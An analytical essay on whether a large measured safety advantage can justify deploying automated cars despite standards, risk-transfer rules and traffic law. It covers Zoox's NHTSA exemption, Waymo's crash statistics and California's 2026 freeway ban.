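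Any such rule also depends on how many groups a regulator divides people into. If there are ten groups whose effects vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 80% system has a 99% chance of leaving no group worse off, while the 10% system has about a 0.5% chance. A strict rule would therefore block nearly every small improvement, and with enough groups it would block large ones too. Koopman's version forbids only a "substantive" increase for an identifiable group, which seems more workable, but someone still has to decide what counts as substantive.

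The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of groups. In Goodall's figures, bus passengers suffer 83% fewer injuries per mile travelled than people in cars, but buses injure nearly twice as many people outside them per vehicle-mile as cars do. By that measure, buses appear to transfer risk from their passengers to people outside. However, they injure fewer outsiders than cars per hour of driving, and also per passenger-mile when a bus carries more than twice as many people as a car. The higher rate per vehicle-mile may also reflect where buses run, which is mostly on crowded city streets.

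Koopman and Widen concede that forbidding risk transfer could limit the total safety benefit. The size of the loss depends on the alternatives. If the only choice is between Goodall's vehicle and no vehicle, the rule means 900 fewer lives saved. If the developer can reprogram the car to slow down near pedestrians, so that it saves 850 occupants and kills no additional pedestrians, the rule means 50 fewer lives saved. Developers whose systems have a large advantage can usually make such changes while keeping more of the benefit. If slowing down led to 8 extra injuries per 100, the 80% system would still prevent 72, but the 10% system would prevent only 2.

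The rule therefore seems reasonable if it requires developers to look for a fix and adopt one that costs little. It is much harder to defend as an absolute ban when no fix exists and the system would save thousands of lives.

### Which groups to check first

A regulator that trusts the 80% figure can give low priority to separate injury counts for groups with more than a fifth of the present harm, but it should set that threshold using the cautious end of the confidence interval. In the imaginary trial with 20 injuries, the interval ended at 0.31, so the guarantee covers only groups with at least 31% of the harm. US pedestrians, at 19%, would still need their own count, such as the one Waymo has published. The regulator can also skip separate counts for most groups that have no particular reason to respond differently. Neither shortcut is safe for the 10% system, because even a group with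 half of the harm could be much worse off.

A large average advantage gives little reassurance about small groups with a known reason for concern, such as wheelchair users, road workers or patients whose kidneys clear a drug slowly. It also gives no information about people who weren't in the trial. If the cars in a trial never drove past a school at closing time, their record can't show how they behave around children there.

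For these groups, direct tests are usually more practical than waiting for injuries. If a car passes 300 realistic, independent encounters with wheelchair users without a dangerous mistake, a regulator can be 95% confident that it makes one in fewer than 1% of such encounters. A rate just below 1% may still be far too high for a city with many wheelchair users, but track tests could reveal a serious blind spot in days. The tests could be repeated after each update, when the European rule would require a new answer and there would be almost no new injury data to base it on.

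## Whether a safety advantage can replace conformance to standards

A technical standard could require every developer to run track tests with wheelchair users, regardless of its crash record. A developer whose cars already injure 80% fewer people than human drivers do might reasonably question the benefit of meeting that standard. The benefit depends on what the standard is for, and some laws accept an equivalent in place of conformance.

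### Three standards for automated cars

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a braking computer that freezes. Engineers list the hazards a fault could create, then rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a driver could keep control. The rating determines how much protection they have to build in. Koopman and Widen point out that the question about control is awkward when the car has no driver.

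ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in a car has broken but the design isn't good enough, for example because a camera can't pick out a pedestrian against low sun. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and improve the design until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

UL 4600 applies to automated vehicles and requires a safety case. It strongly recommends adding up the risks of different hazards, whereas ISO 26262 treats hazards one at a time. It also requires developers to keep checking their assumptions against what happens on the road. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) describes it as a technology-neutral catalogue of good practices. However, the developer decides what "safe" means in its own safety case.

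US law doesn't require carmakers to follow any of these three standards. Koopman and Widen find this remarkable, because other industries whose products can kill people rely heavily on such standards before release.

### What a crash record can take over

Before a car has driven very far, conformance to standards is one of the few reasons to expect it to be safe. A measured safety advantage can largely replace conformance as evidence. Once a fleet has driven far enough to prove an 80% cut in deaths, a certificate adds little to the case that those cars are safer than human drivers on those roads. A 10% cut takes much more driving to prove, so the developer of that system would have to rely for longer on predictions, including those based on conformance. Both developers need predictions again after a major software update or a move to a new city.

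Standards also pass on lessons from accidents, and Koopman and Widen write that they tend to be "written in the metaphorical blood of past mishaps". When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its software was designed on the assumption that people cross only at official crossings, and the car's original emergency braking was off. The industry then revised SAE J3018, its standard for testing automated cars on public roads. Yet when Koopman and Widen wrote, no company still operating said publicly that it followed the revised standard.

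A large safety advantage is a poor substitute for the lessons that standards contain about rare events, because a fleet may not have encountered those events yet. For common hazards, such as queues at traffic lights, a long driving record is probably better evidence than a completed checklist of a standard's requirements.

Some standards create duties that other people rely on. The driver behind relies on a car's brake lights, and a pedestrian relies on cars stopping at a red light. If an automated car ran red lights whenever its software judged the crossing to be clear, pedestrians would no longer know when it was safe to step off the kerb, even if the car hurt fewer people than human drivers do. No crash record can replace this kind of rule. The safety advantage also might not last if the developer measured it while everyone could still assume that cars stop.

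### Koopman and Widen's separate thresholds

Koopman and Widen build this idea into a general account of acceptable safety. In their view, an automated vehicle has to meet all of these conditions:

- It causes no more harm overall than comparable human driving.
- It doesn't shift risk onto vulnerable groups.
- It almost never drives negligently, and it is good at avoiding crashes that other people's mistakes would cause.
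- Its developer follows the industry's safety standards.
- None of its particular features or behaviours creates an unreasonable risk.
- Its developer deals with ethical problems, such as leaving test drivers to take the blame for a badly run programme.

Koopman has since added a condition about the transport system as a whole. Robotaxis that are as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths if they attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer.

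Koopman takes the method from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it *satisficing*. The decision-maker sets an acceptable level for each requirement and looks for a design that meets them all, instead of seeking the best possible score on one measure. Koopman compares this to people in a sealed room, who need both air and water. Beyond a certain point, extra air doesn't help if they have no water. On this view, the 80% system gets no credit for how far it exceeds the first condition. The method also protects developers, because nobody can hold back a car that meets every condition just because it could be safer.

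Koopman and Widen's argument about negligence starts with a passenger who is asleep in an automated car, as its manufacturer allows. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a marked crossing. In the US, a human driver who did this would usually be negligent as a matter of law, because breaking a traffic rule without an excuse is enough. The driver might also face a charge of negligent homicide. Koopman and Widen want the computer driver held to the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible. A computer driver that halved road deaths would still get no "free pass" for a particular death, unless lawmakers chose to change the rules on liability.

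This is a strong argument about who should be held responsible for a death, but a weaker one about whether the cars should be on the road. States license millions of people knowing that some of them will run red lights. A fleet that covers a billion miles a year does as much driving as 100,000 people who each drive 10,000 miles. Every year, some of those people will do something for which they should lose their licences. A rule that the fleet must never do such a thing would be far stricter than the rules for people.

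A court can take one bad driver off the road, but a fault in shared software affects every car in the fleet. Koopman acknowledges that it is hard to decide how to count violations when thousands of cars effectively have the same driver. Koopman and Widen ask for "vanishingly small" amounts of negligent driving, which allows a rate above zero, but they don't suggest a number.

The company whose cars rolled through stop signs had deliberately programmed them to do it, which is different from a car missing a red light because of glare. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions and make roads safer overall. They would still expect people to see the cars as unreasonably risky, and they think companies that find a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it. That seems right even if the study is correct, because with a change in the law, everyone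 else would also know what to expect at a stop sign.

### Rules that block a safer design

The most obvious objection to strict conformance is that a rule can exclude something better. In comments on a robotaxi application, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argued that the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards assume a human operator. The brake standard, for example, requires a pedal, which is useless in a car that a person cannot drive. R Street would prefer standards that specify how well a vehicle must perform.

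Koopman and Widen accept that many of the federal tests need updating, but they reject the complaint that industry standards "stifle innovation". Those standards require developers to analyse and reduce hazards, but don't dictate the technology. Koopman and Widen compare the complaint to the attitude of the man whose company built the Titan submersible, who died when it imploded in 2023. One accident can't show how often standards save lives or delay good designs. But their distinction between the federal tests and industry standards is still useful, because a rule requiring a pedal can permanently keep a safer car without one off the road, whereas requiring a hazard analysis can only delay it.

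Delaying deployment also causes harm, and the harm is greater for a safer system. A developer can avoid most of the delay by doing the analysis during testing, so the objection is strongest when a regulator introduces a requirement at the last minute.

A further objection is that conformance is only a proxy for safety. ISO 26262 more or less treats a car as safe if it works as its designers intended, so a car could conform to it and still make terrible decisions. According to Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, German law relies on the standard for the wrong problem. At junctions, an automated car must stay at least three seconds from a potential collision, unless the manufacturer carries out a state-of-the-art safety evaluation. An evaluation that follows ISO 26262 is presumed to be state of the art, but the standard covers electronic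 faults, not bad decisions such as driving too close to another car.

Compliance with traffic law can mislead in the same way. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of robotaxis that brake so unpredictably that they are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. The driver behind is blamed every time, so the robotaxis have a perfect legal record despite crashing more often. Koopman and Widen therefore want developers to beat human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

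They don't cite any crash figures to show that companies following the standards do better. US carmakers have never had to follow ISO 26262, so the human drivers in the baseline are mostly in cars that weren't required to meet such a standard. When good outcome data conflicts with a certificate about a common kind of crash, the data should count for more. Rare hazards and duties to other people are better reasons for insisting on standards.

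### Laws that accept an equivalent

Several laws let a developer miss a requirement if the result is just as safe. In the US, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can approve an aircraft design that breaks an airworthiness rule if the breach is "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The manufacturer identifies the rule, describes the features that make up for the breach and explains why they provide equivalent safety. In practice, those features have to serve the purpose of that particular rule, so very reliable engines wouldn't make up for a missing emergency exit. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe.

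A looser version is the principle of *globally at least equivalent*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that it allows an organisation to accept one risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much. Under this principle, very reliable engines could in theory make up for a missing exit. Cieslik and colleagues list a similar criterion, "generally at least as good as", among those that other industries use.

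Neither test requires a large advantage, but a large advantage makes equivalence easier to prove. In the imaginary trials, the interval for the 80% system went up to 31 injuries, compared with 100 under existing practice. Under the looser principle, its developer could introduce a new hazard that injured up to 69 people and still be fairly confident of doing no worse than existing practice. The interval for the 10% system went up to 111 injuries, so its developer couldn't confidently offset any new hazard.

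The looser principle also requires adding up different kinds of harm. Ziosi and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem for advanced AI, whose risks range from cyberattacks to discrimination. They also think it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, as it would under Koopman's method.

US vehicle law is somewhere between these two. The U.S. Code generally prohibits the sale of a vehicle that breaks a federal safety standard, but NHTSA, the road safety regulator, can grant temporary exemptions. The text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, gives four possible grounds:

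- Complying would cause the manufacturer substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- It would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without making the vehicle unreasonably less safe.
- Complying would stop the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

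None of these grounds for exemption requires a large safety advantage either, and the one for low-emission vehicles allows a small loss of safety. Under the U.S. Code (2018), a manufacturer that relies on overall safety must supply "a detailed analysis" of how its vehicle achieves it. NHTSA must also find that any exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the safety law.

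### The exemption for Zoox

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recently used the overall-safety ground for a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) exempted its vehicles for demonstrations, the first such exemption for American-built automated vehicles. Later that month, Zoox applied to run a commercial service (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*, 2026). It asked to be exempted from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility and brakes.

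NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox the exemption in July 2026, for two years and up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It found that complying would prevent Zoox from deploying a car with an overall safety level "at least equal" to that of a compliant vehicle.

That finding was mostly about the vehicle, not how well the computer drives it. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA's explanation that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. NHTSA added that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. It considered, for example, whether the car could stop in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview reported by Carrier Management (2026) that the car's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements,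 but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would work properly.

So "overall safety" excluded most of what determines how often the car crashes. Proof of an 80% cut in crashes would have barely helped Zoox show that its car was equivalent without a pedal, though it might have helped with the public-interest finding.

NHTSA addressed the driving itself by attaching conditions to Zoox's exemption. The law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, lists the main ones. Trained remote assistants must always be available, and the cars may not operate in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox has to disclose major software releases and report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger, and the agency can change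 or revoke the exemption. Zoox therefore has to supply a good deal of process and outcome evidence in return for relief from eight standards.

The exemption will probably expire before Zoox can prove a large reduction in deaths. If it deployed 2,500 cars at the start of each year and each drove 50,000 miles annually, the fleet would cover 375 million miles in two years. Proving an 80% cut in deaths takes about 520 million miles. If the law required a measured advantage, it would be almost useless to a company that needs an exemption before it can build a fleet.

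NHTSA also changed its rules in 2026 so that an exemption can cover cars built before it takes effect. It plans to rewrite most of the provisions that Zoox needed relief from. Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also has no manual controls, and Axios thinks it probably won't. US carmakers certify their own vehicles. Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi company Cruise, told Axios that the Zoox decision helps Tesla because it confirms that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. A car that drives badly can currently meet every federal standard. NHTSA is working with a standards group to develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles over the next three years.

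A draft House bill, the BUILD 250 Act, would require manufacturers of automated trucks and buses to have a safety case showing that a vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The safety case would have to cover engineering methods, testing, cybersecurity and how the vehicle responds to vulnerable road users. Like the exemption law, the bill would require only equal safety, but it would require much more evidence about the driving. Baker Donelson describes the efforts in Congress as stalled for now.

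### Duties that an advantage can't offset

British safety law instead requires employers, under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The usual test comes from a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers call a risk reduced to this level *ALARP*, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

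An employer can't refuse a cheap precaution because it has already saved lives by other means. An 80% reduction in injuries is no defence if a £50 guard would have prevented one of the remaining injuries. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act, also expects companies to start from established good practice, which often means following the relevant standards.

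The size of the advantage can still affect how much more a company has to do, because it determines how much risk remains. Suppose human drivers would cause 13.5 deaths over a fleet's yearly mileage. The 80% system would cause 2.7 and the 10% system about 12. A precaution that costs £3 million a year and prevents a tenth of the remaining deaths would cost about £11 million per death prevented for the 80% system, but only £2.5 million for the 10% system. British officials value preventing a road death at somewhat more than £2 million. The 10% system's developer would almost certainly have to take the precaution, while the 80% system's developer could argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

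ALARP also has a lower limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe three bands of risk, the lowest of which needs no further treatment. Most of a very safe system's hazards could fall in that band, and its developer could then stop looking for ways to reduce their risk. Whether a hazard falls there depends on how much risk remains, not on how much safer the system is than existing practice.

Drug manufacturing rules are less flexible, since they apply in full to even the most effective drug. One reason is that the drug's advantage depends on them. If properly made tablets cut deaths by 80% in a trial, but one patient in ten later gets tablets with no active ingredient, the cut falls to 72%, and nobody can tell from the trial which patients are unprotected.

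Enforcing manufacturing standards can hurt patients when it interrupts the supply of a very effective drug. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found shredded quality records and other serious problems at an Indian factory that made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that helps cure most testicular cancers. The factory stopped production, and by spring 2023 many US cancer centres were short of the drug. The FDA then allowed temporary imports from a Chinese manufacturer that didn't have US approval. Cisplatin's large benefit was a good reason to find another supply quickly, but it wasn't evidence that the factory's records were reliable.

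### Unreasonable risk and the human baseline

Carmakers and regulators often define safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*. Koopman and Widen list what US regulators consider when they apply this test, including how severe and likely the harm is, how useful the product is, and whether a better design is feasible. Regulators therefore give some weight to a product's benefits. But because NHTSA pursues specific defects, an 80% lower crash rate wouldn't excuse an air bag that doesn't inflate.

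The test also misses problems that a comparison with human drivers would catch. Koopman points out that the most dangerous model on the road can pass if nobody can find a specific defect behind its crashes. Koopman also imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. Perhaps no single fault would be serious enough for a recall, yet the roads would be more dangerous than they are now. A regulator needs both tests to catch both kinds of problem.

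Under UN and European rules, an automated car that is safer overall than human drivers must still meet other requirements. Nolte and colleagues reviewed UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated ones. Both define an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Both also require manufacturers to show that their design and testing leave no unreasonable risk, and that the car obeys traffic rules.

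| Rules | Comparison with human driving | Traffic law |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | No riskier than a competent, careful driver | Must comply |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The same, within the conditions the system is designed for | Must comply |
| German approval rules | In one place, no significant danger beyond the usual local risk; in another, safer than human driving | Must be able to comply |
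| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Acceptably low risk of a violation |

Using careful drivers as the baseline, instead of the usual average drivers, matters most when the claimed advantage is small. Suppose careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as average drivers. The system with an 80% advantage over average drivers would have 0.4 times the careful drivers' death rate and still pass easily, while the system with a 10% advantage would have 1.8 times their rate and fail.

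The German rules are the hardest to interpret. Some passages accept a normal level of risk, but others require the authorities to withdraw a permit if they can't rule out danger to life and limb. Taken literally, the stricter passages would prohibit even a car that reduced deaths by 99%. Nolte and colleagues observe that such wording would prohibit automated driving altogether, since no car is free of risk.

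They find the British Act the most consistent of the laws they reviewed. An automated car has to travel "safely" and "legally", so a good safety record doesn't excuse routine law-breaking. But the Act defines travelling legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, which allows licensing of a fleet that will occasionally run a red light. The government still has to decide how low that risk must be.

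## Waymo's crash record and the California freeway ban

Waymo has the best-documented safety advantage of any automated-car company, about as large as the imaginary 80% system's. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company would expect from people driving the same distance. Less than five months later, California barred the cars from its freeways.

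### Waymo's figures and its human baseline

Waymo publishes the comparison on its website for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. The counts in the first three rows of the table follow from the percentages and differences Waymo gives.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
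|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The last three rows are good evidence that Waymo's cars do not shift risk to people outside them. The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, 48% fewer than expected, and they make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes.

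Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human baseline comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half. It also gives more weight in the baseline to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common per mile in dense parts of a city.

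The 95% figure is less certain than the 82% figure because it depends on only three crashes. Even if the baseline is exactly right, the 95% interval for the rate ratio is about 0.01 to 0.15. Waymo also relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the ratio to about 0.10, still a 90% reduction.

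### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has done its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports about self-driving cars from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed many duplicates, along with incidents that happened on private property or with a person driving. That left 736 crashes, some of them scrapes so minor that no ordinary driver would report them.

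The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, again without freeways, was 4.06. Waymo therefore had 68% fewer crashes per mile (rate ratio 0.32, interval 0.25 to 0.40).

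This is lower than Waymo's 82% mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For crashes with injuries, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, though it is based on just 14 Waymo crashes. In another seven, the reports didn't say how badly anyone was hurt. If people were injured in all seven, the reduction would be about 72%.

The estimated reduction also depends on which crashes are counted. Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against the self-driving cars. Counting only the 25 of Waymo's 64 crashes that were a definite "yes" would give a reduction of 88%.

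The two studies' human baselines differ more than their injury results suggest. In San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found about 1.3, which would rise to about 1.9 if corrected for unreported crashes. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's baseline gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use. That weighting seems fairer to Waymo, but the gap shows how much one reasonable choice can change a baseline.

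The results for particular kinds of crash are often too imprecise to be much use. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones, with an interval that just included no difference. So they don't seem to brake unpredictably, as Koopman and Widen's imaginary fleet does.

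The study is also not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied both the mileage and the original crash reports. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results show the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### How much bias the 82% can absorb

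Waymo's rate ratio for injury crashes is 0.18. This gives an E-value of about 10.6, so only a very strong hidden factor could explain the whole advantage by itself. With 183 crashes, chance makes little difference. Even at the cautious end of the interval, a rate ratio of about 0.21, the E-value is about 9.

Several smaller biases could still add up, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of three: the correction for unreported crashes, the weighting by district, and the fact that many robotaxis are empty. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 25 of those 31 crashes caused no injury, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others, Waymo would have had about 38% more injury crashes.

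| Change to Waymo's comparison | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 74% |
| Empty cars' crashes hurt people as often as occupied cars' | 75% |
| Human rates from the wider urban areas in the IIHS study | 68% |
| All three changes | 35% |

(The fourth row keeps the correction for unreported crashes and leaves out Atlanta, which the IIHS study didn't cover.)

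The bottom row is too harsh on Waymo. The company has to report minor injuries that ordinary drivers often don't, so removing the correction for this makes the comparison unfair. Empty cars also protect people, although Teoh and colleagues point out that this benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis add traffic to the roads. Even so, a substantial advantage remains after all three changes, whereas any one of them would eliminate a 10% advantage.

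Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, so some of the 82% reduction could come from equipment such as automatic emergency braking. A 2024 study of insurance claims by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, some of them Waymo employees, addressed this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models driven by humans. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo still had about 90% fewer injury claims.

### The early-stopping argument

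The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin thinks results like these would end a medical trial. In a *New York Times* essay quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he wrote that doctors stop a trial when a treatment works so well that "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". More than 39,000 Americans had died on the roads in the previous year, and he saw a public health duty to expand the use of automated cars quickly.

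Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol then organised the clinicians' open letter of May 2026. The signatories ask state and local governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with evidence-based rules, and criticise efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. They also ask for standardised federal reporting from all automated-car companies, so they want more outcome evidence as well as faster deployment. According to Axios, Slotkin is an executive at a Pennsylvania health system and co-founded a firm that invests in healthcare start-ups. Slotkin says that neither organiser is paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in an automated-car company.

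Waymo's injury result would meet the strictest trial stopping rule described earlier. That rule requires a result about 4.6 standard errors from no effect at the first look, and Waymo's is more than 20 away, so chance did not produce it. But stopping rules only protect against chance, and a trial's monitoring committee can rely on them because randomisation has already ruled out most other explanations. Nobody assigned Waymo's trips at random. The company chose the cities and roads, and its researchers had to construct a comparison group afterwards.

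A randomised comparison would need fairly few miles to detect a large advantage. A ride-hailing service that offered both driverless and human-driven cars could randomly assign willing passengers to one or the other. If the ratio is 0.18, about 4 million miles in each group would probably be enough to show fewer injury crashes, provided someone recorded injuries the same way for both.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the human rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, counting a crash once for each vehicle in it. In an interview in NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, Slotkin acknowledged two fatal crashes and said neither was Waymo's fault. If there were no others by June 2026, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would still have two or fewer about 6% of the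 time. The data suggest fewer deaths, but Waymo has driven only about half of the 520 million miles needed to demonstrate an 80% cut.

When a drug trial stops early, patients in the comparison group can usually get the new drug, but its maker still needs approval and has to follow the manufacturing rules. So even if the analogy holds, it supports wider access to the cars but doesn't show that regulators can drop their other requirements.

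Some critics of the industry use the same analogy to reach the opposite conclusion. *AI vs. Human Drivers* also quotes a co-author of a book on automated driving, who argued that a drug trial with so many deaths and injuries would have been stopped. But a trial's monitoring committee compares the deaths in both groups. Cancer trials continue despite deaths among patients on the new drug, as long as the drug doesn't appear to cause more deaths than it prevents.

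### Changing software and individual crashes

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer on the road.

Waymo's older figures provide a partial answer. Through December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles and also reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes. Subtracting those totals from the June ones leaves about 61 injury crashes in the latest 100 million miles, compared with about 358 expected for human drivers, an 83% reduction. This result is approximate because Waymo added Atlanta to the total and may have revised older counts. The advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from old versions and has lasted through at least some updates,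 though these figures can't rule out a bad update in the future.

Reimer also thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Waymo has about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twentieth as many serious ones, so it already meets a tenfold standard for serious crashes but not for injury crashes overall. A larger fleet doesn't obviously justify a stricter standard by its size alone, because if every robotaxi mile replaces a human one, a larger fleet with the same crash rate relative to human drivers prevents more injuries. The better reason for a stricter standard is that a larger fleet drives in more places, and a fault in shared software affects more cars at once.

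Koopman objects in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that people will judge the cars by individual crashes rather than averages, asking after each bad crash whether they would have avoided it themselves. In 2023 a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved off again with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Koopman argues that no reasonable human driver would have done that, and that a low crash rate was no defence. Koopman considers a positive risk balance only "table stakes", the minimum needed to take part.

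Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, takes the opposite view. After the IIHS study came out, he said in a statement carried by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by data over millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". That is a good way to judge whether the cars are safer on average. Koopman may well be right about how the public will react, but public anger isn't evidence that the average is wrong.

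A single incident can still be evidence of a specific fault. The Cruise crash revealed that the software could lose track of a person the car had just run over, which no crash rate would have shown. A regulator can accept Waymo's 82% figure and still insist that the company fix a fault like that before it injures anyone else.

Slotkin thinks automated cars have an advantage here. Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and the company issued a recall to update the software. Slotkin called the violations serious but said that human drivers pass school buses illegally hundreds of thousands of times a year, while a robot's mistake "can be rapidly remedied with a software update". However, Waymo's first attempt at a remedy on the freeways did not work.

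### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed restrictions, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo filed a federal recall report in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported that the cars began gradually returning to freeways in late July.

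On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it.

The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off California's freeways, because the cars had kept entering active construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

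The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had also paused freeway rides outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A spokesperson said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week, and kept testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Freeway service was still suspended on 20 November, according to *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026), and the DMV had given no date for a decision.

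### What the crash record could not supply

To return to freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The 82% figure does little to show this, partly because it comes from a comparison with human drivers on surface streets. The IIHS study also left out freeways, because Waymo didn't run driverless cars on them during the study period.

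Crash counts also leave out cars that drive into a closed lane without hitting anything. A car that passes a road crew at speed without touching anyone adds to the miles driven without an injury. A few harmless entries don't show that entering work zones is safe, either. If 16 cars have done so and nobody was hurt, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Road workers also rely on drivers to respect a closure, much as pedestrians rely on cars to stop at a red light.

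Waymo's fleet has already had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, so it would take a great many accidents in work zones to cancel its overall benefit. But the ban applies only to freeways, so Waymo can keep preventing crashes on ordinary streets while it works on the problem. The safety lost to the ban is limited to whatever advantage the cars have on freeways, which neither comparison measures, plus any extra risk when robotaxis take slower streets or passengers decide to drive themselves.

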